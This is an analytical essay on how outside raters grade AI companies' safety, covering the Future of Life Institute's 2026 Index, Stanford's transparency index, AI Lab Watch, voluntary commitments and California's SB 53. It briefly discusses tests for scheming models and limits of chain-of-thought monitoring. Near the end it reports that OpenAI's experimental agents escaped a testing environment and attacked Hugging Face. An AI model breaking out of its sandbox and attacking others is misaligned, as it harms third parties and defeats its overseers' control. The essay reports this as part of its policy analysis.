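Companies that answer the survey seem to get better grades. The five companies that completed it ranked above the four that did not. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but their answers also give reviewers something to credit, and the institute counts taking part as a separate indicator. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies.

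### The Summer 2026 grades

The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus sign adds 0.3 and a minus sign subtracts 0.3. A domain's score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
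|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
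| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

All nine companies have a higher overall score than the average of their letter grades. Anthropic's six letters average (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55, but its score is 2.66. The institute rounds each domain score down to the nearest letter when it prints the grades, but uses the unrounded scores to calculate the overall average. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives one of these unrounded scores, OpenAI's 2.54 for Risk Assessment, which is closer to a B- (2.7) than to the C+ (2.3) that the institute prints.

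The overall grades also round down. OpenAI gets a C for 2.28 because a C+ starts at 2.30. An extra 0.12 in a single domain would have made up the 0.02 difference. If seven reviewers graded that domain and one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its domain score would have risen by 1/7, or about 0.14, which would probably have been enough for a C+.

Rounding to the nearest letter instead would change six of the nine overall grades. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would fail. eWeek and other outlets led with the finding that no company had beaten a C+, but that finding and the finding that three companies failed both depend on the rounding rule. Rounding down is a reasonable convention, since a student who scores 69 in an exam with a pass mark of 70 has not passed, but the numerical scores are better for comparing companies.

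Even these scores are too precise in places. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba by 0.01, although Alibaba has better letter grades, so the two are effectively tied.

### Mistakes in the published report

The Future of Life Institute's published material contains a few inconsistencies and an omission, none of which changes a score. OpenAI has a C in the table but a C+ in the text below it, with the same score of 2.28 in both places. The report refers to "eight companies" but lists nine. It also describes a survey of 35 questions, but the survey's introduction gives the number as 34, which matches the total across its four sections. The institute's web page lists values only for whole letter grades, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, although most of the grades include a plus or minus.

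Mistakes in the evidence matter more, because the reviewers had that evidence when they graded. Z.ai told the institute that it had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, run a live emergency drill and set up a round-the-clock rota. The file for Current Harms lists these measures under Alibaba, which did not answer the survey. The institute praises Z.ai's incident response elsewhere in the report, so at least one person seems to have known that the measures were Z.ai's. But the error may have helped Alibaba in Current Harms, where the two companies got the same grade.

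In the published survey answers, OpenAI's column contains Google DeepMind's reply about late changes to Gemini. The section on outside testing also lists models from the previous edition, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered about newer models.

A discrepancy over OpenAI's lobbying is harder to explain. The institute reports a reviewer's criticism that OpenAI opposed California's SB 53. The file lists "no public stance" on that bill, but it also quotes a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor not to add state rules to federal ones. The reviewer may have read the letter as opposition, or known something that was not in the file. Experts can legitimately do either, but as a result readers cannot always trace a judgement back to the published evidence.

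### What reviewers wrote about the top three

Reviewers considered Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed. One praised its tests for models that scheme against their developers or automate AI research. Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) and a specification of how its models should behave. But one reviewer complained of "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Another wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

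OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on Risk Assessment, and two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of dangers. Reviewers disliked that the company's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. They also objected to its politics, and one noted its "connection to super PAC Leading the Future", a campaign group that opposes AI regulation it considers burdensome. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped found the group, although OpenAI says it does not fund any such group directly.

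Reviewers credited Google DeepMind for watermarking AI-generated content and for tying its security measures to levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. They criticised "a lack of clear decision-making authority", since outsiders cannot tell who could stop a release against senior executives' wishes. They also contrasted the public warnings of its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's lobbying against regulation.

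That criticism raises the question of which organisation the panel is grading. Much of the evidence listed under Google DeepMind is about its parent company, including the parent's cloud contracts with governments. Some is about Character.AI, a chatbot company that families sued, along with Google, over the deaths of teenagers. Google replied that Character.AI is a separate company that designed its own models. Holding a laboratory's owner responsible for what happens to its technology makes sense, but it makes the grade less informative about the laboratory.

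All three did badly on Existential Safety. Reviewers accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Grades were just as poor in the previous edition, when Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it.

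Some of the reviewers' objections were technical. Anthropic and others hope to catch dangerous behaviour through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but one reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention". Another criticised monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

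A checklist could record that a company does this research, but only an expert can judge whether it is likely to work. But the reviewers may be wrong, and other specialists think these methods are among the most promising available. A company's grade for Existential Safety therefore depends partly on its reviewers' views on an unsettled scientific question.

### What they wrote about the three that failed

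xAI is the only failing company that has published a safety framework. Reviewers thought parts of it useful but found that it doesn't say who decides what happens when a model passes a threshold, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also found "gaping holes" in its tests, including no data on how well its model Grok can do AI research.

One incident contributed heavily to xAI's F for Current Harms. Researchers estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first blamed users, then announced technical limits on editing images of real people. Journalists found that users could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

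DeepSeek gave the panel very little to read. It has no safety framework of its own, and reviewers found almost nothing on tests for dangerous capabilities. The file does include a security lapse. Security researchers found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million records, including users' conversations. DeepSeek never replied to the researchers, although someone secured the database within about half an hour of their warning.

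Mistral ranked last the first time it was graded. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but has not published the framework it promised, and its models did poorly on safety benchmarks. Reviewers also judged its leaders the most dismissive of the risks. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" that help large companies shut out smaller ones.

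### Endorsing a ban on superintelligence

One of the ten indicators under Information Sharing is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The definition given to reviewers describes a broad coalition of supporters but does not name the organiser. Elsewhere in the file, the institute, whose initials are FLI, calls the statement "the FLI's superintelligence statement".

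The institute marks companies partly on whether they support its own campaign for a ban. It argues that a signature, especially from a company's leadership, publicly commits the company to restraint. But a developer could take great care over its models and still think a ban unwise or unenforceable.

A signature is also weak evidence of a company's practice. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, is the only leader of a rated company to have signed. Yet Z.ai has no safety framework and got an F for Existential Safety, where a reviewer described its reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity". At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a few employees signed but no senior executives did.

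The indicator can't have much effect on the ranking. If a reviewer weights all ten indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on one of them raises the domain score by 4.0 ÷ 10 = 0.4, and the overall score by 0.4 ÷ 6, or about 0.07. That could give OpenAI a C+ or put Alibaba above Z.ai, but no other company would change places. The indicator for taking part in the institute's survey has the same effect. Dropping both indicators would take little away from the Index and would remove an easy reason to distrust it.

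### Military use and the Minab school

The institute added two indicators to Current Harms in 2026, one on safety incidents and one on military use. The military indicator covers how extensively a company supplies armed forces, as well as its policies and safeguards for that work. The institute reasons that a failure in war can kill people, and that defence contracts may tempt companies to relax their rules.

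There were several developments in military use to assess. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024. Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic supplied its models to American intelligence and defence agencies through the contractor Palantir.

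Anthropic prohibits two uses of its models, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Two days after that refusal, on 28 February, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The file gives a death toll of 175 to 180, mostly girls aged seven to twelve, while the institute's introduction refers to around 120 children. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic's model Claude may have been used in the targeting through Palantir's Maven system. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the American military was still investigating when evidence collection ended in June. Anthropic's chief executive,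 Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision.

Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, calls this the Index's central contradiction. But coming first with a C+ does not make a company safe, and most of Anthropic's lead comes from other domains. Even if Claude turns out to have played no part, Amodei's answer is useful evidence because it shows that Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would allow the military to use Claude to help choose targets, as long as a person approves the strike.

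The panel treated the companies unevenly. Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. One criticised its "questionable military engagements", but another praised its limits, and it still got the highest grade in the domain. Its reported link to a particular strike probably explains the attention. Mistral earns 10–15% of its revenue from defence, and Mensch has said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". xAI has promoted its work for soldiers without emphasising any limits. The published summary includes no similar comment from the panel on either company.

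Reviewers may also disagree about what a good company would do. Some people think AI developers should stay out of war, while others think they have a duty to help democracies defend themselves. The institute's definition covers both the amount of military work and the care taken over it, without specifying which matters more, so two reviewers could reasonably give the same record a B and an F.

### Confidential grades

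The institute publishes only the panel's averages, so outsiders cannot measure the Index's reliability. They also do not know who graded which domain. If the harshest reviewers graded Existential Safety, that could partly explain why it was the weakest domain. Comparing companies within a domain is safer, since the same reviewers presumably graded every company.

The scores show that the panel sometimes disagreed. An F is worth 0 and the next grade up, a D-, is worth 0.7, so a domain score between 0 and 0.7 means that some reviewers gave the company an F and others did not.

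In at least two of the five domains where Mistral received an F, reviewers disagreed about whether it had failed. Its overall score of 0.33 means that its six domain scores add up to about 1.98. The D- for Information Sharing contributes less than 1.0, so the five F domains must add up to roughly 1. Each of them is below 0.7, so at least two must be above zero. The same calculation shows that reviewers also disagreed about Z.ai and DeepSeek. It cannot show whether the disagreements came from a single generous reviewer or an evenly divided panel.

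The institute says it gives reviewers discretion so that they can use their expertise, and it relies on written grading scales for consistency. It concedes that there is "an inherent tension" between discretion and consistency. Confidentiality may let academics who work with these companies grade more frankly, since nobody will know what grades they gave. But the institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone. Readers could then tell whether a difference such as the 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is larger than the usual disagreement between reviewers.

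### A campaigner as rater

Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned a UN conference about AI the same week the Index appeared. David Krueger of the University of Montreal started a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a comment for the institute's website. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

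The Future of Life Institute says that its panellists volunteered and that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It presumably means conflicts involving the rated companies, because advisers to its board member Jaan Tallinn have recommended grants to organisations led by two of the panellists. The institute also accepts that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". It says less about its own part in choosing the indicators and compiling the evidence, which also affects the grades.

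Leaving out Existential Safety, the domain closest to the institute's cause, is one way to test how much this matters. The effect can be estimated from the letter grades, since each covers a known range of scores. Anthropic would score between 2.85 and 2.94 and get a B-, and OpenAI would get a C+. The companies would stay in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba might swap places. A panel less worried about extinction might therefore have given higher grades, but it would probably have ranked the companies similarly.

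The reviewers also have different priorities. One complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and are "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". That reviewer also doubted that better alignment, meaning training models to do what people intend, would be enough. Chatbots that encourage psychosis or suicide may be pleasing their users too well. This worry differs from the fear of a superintelligence escaping control, and a panel concerned only with extinction would probably not have raised it.

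### When a company publishes nothing

A company that publishes nothing about its safety tests usually gets the same grade as one that doesn't run any. The institute acknowledges this problem and says it chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. Companies can fill the gaps by answering the survey, and one that declines has less reason to object to its grade.

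Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others thought it relevant that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F. Since the scale has no grade for insufficient evidence, a reader cannot distinguish these Fs from xAI's F, or from an F for proven misconduct. A separate "not enough information" mark would fix this, but it might reward companies for withholding information.

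Chinese companies may be silent for other reasons. They are used to dealing with regulators rather than publishing voluntary policies. Chinese law requires them to register algorithms, carry out security assessments before release and label AI-generated content, with heavy penalties for violations. The file also cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so its silence may not be entirely its own choice.

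The institute tries to correct for this by summarising the relevant Chinese rules for the reviewers in each domain. These summaries may have raised the companies' ratings a little, since the institute writes that the ratings largely reflect the regulatory environment rather than "independent safety leadership". But according to the file, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, so obeying the law does not show that a company has tested for those risks.

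The adjustment has not made the grading entirely consistent. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have signed the same Chinese safety commitments, and none has published a framework, but Alibaba and Z.ai got a D- for Safety Frameworks while DeepSeek got an F. The institute explains that reviewers gave the first two some credit for having dedicated safety teams, which are not really part of a framework. It gave all three companies identically worded recommendations, which suggests the panel found little to say about any of them individually.

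### The companies' replies

Most companies have avoided discussing the method in public. After the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it would keep innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities", and xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply: "Legacy media lies." OpenAI told The Independent that it worked with outside experts and tested its models rigorously. None of these comments addresses a particular grade.

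Mistral objected to the method in 2026, telling Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mistral's customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and the company argues that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further). This is much harder for a company that gives away the model itself. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open models, and none of them scored above a D-.

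Openness does not explain most of Mistral's grades, because a company can publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous capabilities whether or not it releases its weights. Testing before release is arguably more important for an open model, because the company cannot recall it if someone later discovers a danger. Mistral also disputes how serious the danger is. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports that Mensch described the American safety debate as a cover for his rivals' negligence and said that Mistral would not slow down.

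## Checking disclosures and promises item by item

Several ratings are based on counting the answers to a long list of narrow factual questions, usually about what a company discloses or whether it has kept a promise. This is because two experts may disagree about whether a company's plan for controlling its models would work, but they should be able to agree on whether the company has published one.

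### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that companies can build into many products. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about theirs. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 questions, with one point for each question on which a company discloses enough.

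Of the 100 questions, 34 are about what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 are about the model and its release, and 36 are about what happens afterwards. Ten questions are in the groups on risks and on safeguards built into the model, although a few others also concern safety, such as the one on whistleblowers. All the questions count equally, so a company gets one point for reporting how much water its final training run used, the same as for testing the model's risks before release and publishing the results at launch.

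The researchers asked each company to report on its own practices, and seven did. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers looked for the information themselves, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. One of the lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team discloses this and says the scores were already final.

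### Three questions about Anthropic

The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the evidence and score for each question. Under the third question, a company that gathers training data with a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, must disclose the crawler's name and how a website can opt out. Anthropic earned the point because it had published that its crawler is called ClaudeBot and that it respects robots.txt, a file in which websites list what crawlers should leave alone. The researchers did not have to test whether ClaudeBot obeys the file or decide whether crawling is fair to website owners.

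To earn the point for Question 13, a company must disclose all the methods it uses to process its data. Anthropic's model card mentions several, "including deduplication and classification". The researchers gave no point, partly because "including" leaves open whether there were others. The rule is strict, but a second scorer applying it would probably agree.

Question 10 covers how much a company pays the people who write or label its training data, where they live and what protections they have. Anthropic got no point because it had published wellbeing standards for these workers but not their pay. Yet a company gets the point under the scoring rules if it "discloses that it is not aware of data laborer practices", so admitting ignorance can score higher than publishing standards to protect workers. This is defensible in an index of transparency, since the admission is useful to the public,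 but would not make sense in an index of good conduct.

Anthropic got only three points on the first 17 questions, which are all about data. On ten of the others, it answered that the information was proprietary. It added that naming the sources of its licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". This is true, though it may also be a convenient excuse.

### Open about unsafe practices

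A company can be open in ways that make its models more dangerous. The Index gives a point for releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, even though anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards. A company that ran weak safety tests and published every detail would also score higher than one that ran excellent tests and kept them private, though outsiders could at least see that the published tests were weak.

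IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14. The average was just under 41. Writer and AI21 Labs had the next highest scores. All three leaders sell mainly to businesses, which presumably ask more questions before they buy, and neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute rates any of them. Readers can therefore infer little from IBM's score about how it would handle a model that could help someone build a weapon.

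The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little incentive to aim for a very good one. Most companies publish test results for their models, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how much the test questions overlap with its training data, so readers can't tell how much of a good result comes from memorization.

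### Three editions of the Index

The average score rose sharply in 2024 and then fell almost as far.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Top score | Source of information | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports | Original 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies' reports, research on the other six | Revised 100 |

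Much of the rise came from a change in method. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts the companies had never published. On average, each company disclosed something new on 16.6 questions. The public benefited, and the new disclosures suggest that companies had been withholding some information only because nobody had asked for it.

The fall is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues describe it as a loss of the progress made in 2024, but they had rewritten the questions and added new companies. Amazon's loss of two points and Anthropic's of five could easily be due to the new questions. Meta lost 29 points, about half its score, and since Amazon lost only two on the same questions, Meta probably did become less open. Mistral lost 37, but it wrote its own report in 2024 and not in 2025, and companies that write their own reports score considerably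 higher.

Comparing a single disclosure over time avoids this problem. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. It had become less open about both, even though its overall score of 66 in 2025 was far above the 25 it got in 2023.

### AI Lab Watch

On his site AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman scored companies on what they did rather than what they disclosed, although the evidence had to be public. He listed actions that would make a catastrophe less likely, grouped them into categories, and combined each company's results into a weighted total. In the last version, Google DeepMind scored 20% overall and Meta 5%.

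The categories include preventing catastrophic misuse, protecting models from theft, sharing information about risks, and planning for the possibility that dangerous abilities appear soon. On planning, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek 0%. On sharing information about risks, Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28%, Google DeepMind 13%, and Microsoft, Meta and DeepSeek 0%.

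Scores for security were lower still. Five of the seven companies got 0%, and the best got 5%. This is partly because Stein-Perlman's standard was that companies should be preparing to keep their models safe from the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research. A company could have good security against today's threats and still fall far short of this standard.

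AI Lab Watch and the Stanford index differ on how open companies should be. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to share information about incidents and dangers but keep private some research on making models more capable, presumably because publishing it would help others build dangerous models sooner. The Stanford index gives points for describing a model's architecture in detail and for releasing training code, so a company could gain points there for a disclosure that loses it credit on AI Lab Watch.

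In the comments under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked why the site had so many numbers if its author didn't trust them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute. That may have been true, but the scores have to be kept up to date. According to a notice on the site, which gives no reason, Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it as of September 2025 and might return or hand it over to someone else. The scores are now more than a year old, and they don't cover the newest models or the frameworks that companies have since rewritten.

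### Whether the tests support the claims

Stein-Perlman also started a companion site, AISafetyClaims.org, to examine what companies conclude from their dangerous-capability evaluations. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* describes the site as "approximately the only analysis" of these tests. A company can publish both a test result and a reassuring conclusion without a good argument connecting them, and checklists of disclosures tend to miss this problem.

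Suppose a company reports that its model answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, and concludes that the model is safe to release. Unless the company says what score would have led to the opposite conclusion, readers can't tell whether it would have called the model safe at 80% too. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* describes a gap of this kind that Stein-Perlman found at OpenAI. OpenAI had claimed that its models would not meaningfully help novices create biological threats, but gave no justification.

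Other companies published even less. According to Stein-Perlman's post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Meta announced that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber dangers but did not share the results. Amazon did the same after a small amount of red-teaming on its Nova models. Both companies would pass a check on whether they had run tests and fail one on whether they had published the results, but neither check would assess the quality of the tests.

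An expert panel would have to judge that, and its answer may matter less than it seems. In the same post, Stein-Perlman doubted that test results would often change a company's decisions about training or releasing a model.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary promises, including to test models before release, guard model weights against theft and develop ways to label AI-generated content. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the companies had kept their promises. Two of the four researchers also work on the Stanford index, and their method is similar to the index's.

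The team split the eight promises into 30 indicators, keeping the original wording, and scored each company 1 or 0 on each indicator. A 1 meant the researchers had found enough evidence in the company's own public documents by the end of 2024. They did not use leaks or press reports.

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

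Security for model weights was by far the weakest item, with an average of 17%. It has three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Across 16 companies that makes 48 possible points, and 17% of 48 is about eight. Eleven companies scored none, so Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI must have earned all eight between them.

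A company can score zero without having broken its promise. Only one of the eight promises was about reporting to the public, so a company could protect its weights as agreed without publishing anything about it. Security is also the area where companies have the best reason to disclose little. Some of the companies that scored zero barely develop their own models, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this, but argue that companies could usually reveal more without harming themselves.

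The promises were also narrower than they sounded. The July 2023 version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so on a strict reading, a company that never built such a model had promised very little. The version for companies that signed that September covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

Some of the wording was too vague to score with a simple yes or no. For example, one indicator is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Nearly every company has such a team, but whether it has any power depends on what happens when it objects to a launch. When scorers disagreed, the researchers wrote more specific criteria, which should have made the scores more reliable but also meant that the companies were partly judged on criteria they had never agreed to.

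Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises state what would count as evidence of keeping them. Companies could then publish a report, for instance six months later, on what they had done about each promise and what they would have done without it.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because they gave companies a deadline for publishing a framework. By METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories still had none in December 2025. The other twelve are the companies in SaferAI's table. Mistral and Z.ai were among the signatories still without a framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

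An item-by-item check works best for questions such as whether a company has published a safety framework. The company's website is enough to settle the matter, and Mistral's objections to how other raters treat open models don't affect the answer. However, the check gives the twelve companies equal credit, even though SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework far above Cohere's.

Checking promises also cannot count against a company that made none. Neither Mistral nor DeepSeek has a framework, but only Mistral broke a promise, because DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments. That does not make DeepSeek safer. If raters looked only at broken promises, companies would do best in the ratings by promising nothing.

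### Missing and late model cards

xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with its promise to share evaluation results, is a stronger mark against it than a low score for a badly worded framework. xAI chose the promise itself, and anyone could check whether it had kept it.

Other companies have also released models without the usual documents. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as released without a model card and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as released without a technical safety report. A wiki is a weak source, and the entries don't record whether the companies published anything later.

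A rating can depend on when the rater checks. If a company publishes a model card six weeks after launch, a rater who checks on launch day records a failure, while one who checks two months later records a success. The launch-day result is more relevant to safety, because by the time the card appears, millions of people may already be using the model and outsiders have lost the chance to object before release. A good tracker would record both the launch date and the date the card was published.

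A company that hasn't published a card may just have been slow to write up its tests, or may have decided that a small update didn't need a separate document. But if it promised to publish one, it no longer has a right to be trusted on the matter.

### When a framework has legal force

Until 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large frontier developers must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new or substantially changed model. They must also send the state regular assessments of the risk from models they use internally.

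SB 53 mostly lets companies decide what to promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, called this a very low floor, because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it. A company may even loosen its plan, as several have, provided it makes the change before violating the existing terms.

The first public accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

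OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. Encode is a campaign group whose leader sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel.

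So checking whether a company applied the safeguards it had promised can turn into an argument over what a sentence means. The second half of OpenAI's defence is also hard to check, because the company admits that it has no definitive test of how long a model can work alone and relies on approximate ones. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### The missing risk tiers

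The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy that SB 53 requires, and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons (such as biological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that no tiers appeared in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

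OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating, "critical," for cyberattacks. It said the new document shows how its existing practices fit particular legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control as a separate category, so the older ratings do not separately cover the area where OpenAI had recently had trouble.

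This looks like a stronger case than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can search the three documents for the tiers. A court would still have to decide whether OpenAI broke the law by leaving them out and, if so, how many times. If each release counts as one violation, the maximum fine is $3 million. If each missing tier counts separately, there are 3 × 4 = 12 violations and the maximum is $12 million. Neither fine would matter much to OpenAI, which Wan and colleagues described in 2025 as the most valuable private company in the world, but a formal finding that it had broken its own safety rules might matter more.

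### California sues OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to add rules to the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

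The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation that month. At the end of September, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*, 2026).

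The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Much of the case is about OpenAI's promises. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant watch, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If he wins on that point, a company's public statements about safety could expose it to penalties even where no AI law applies.

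Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published technical reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

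If the state's account is right, even an attorney general with subpoenas has struggled to learn how OpenAI ran its tests, so a rater with only the company's website is unlikely to learn more.

### The EU Code and the incentive to promise less

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a regulator, the AI Office, does the checking and can compare a company's promises with information that the public may never see. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the AI Act behind it. Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent than non-signatories, mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. More open companies may simply have been more willing to sign.

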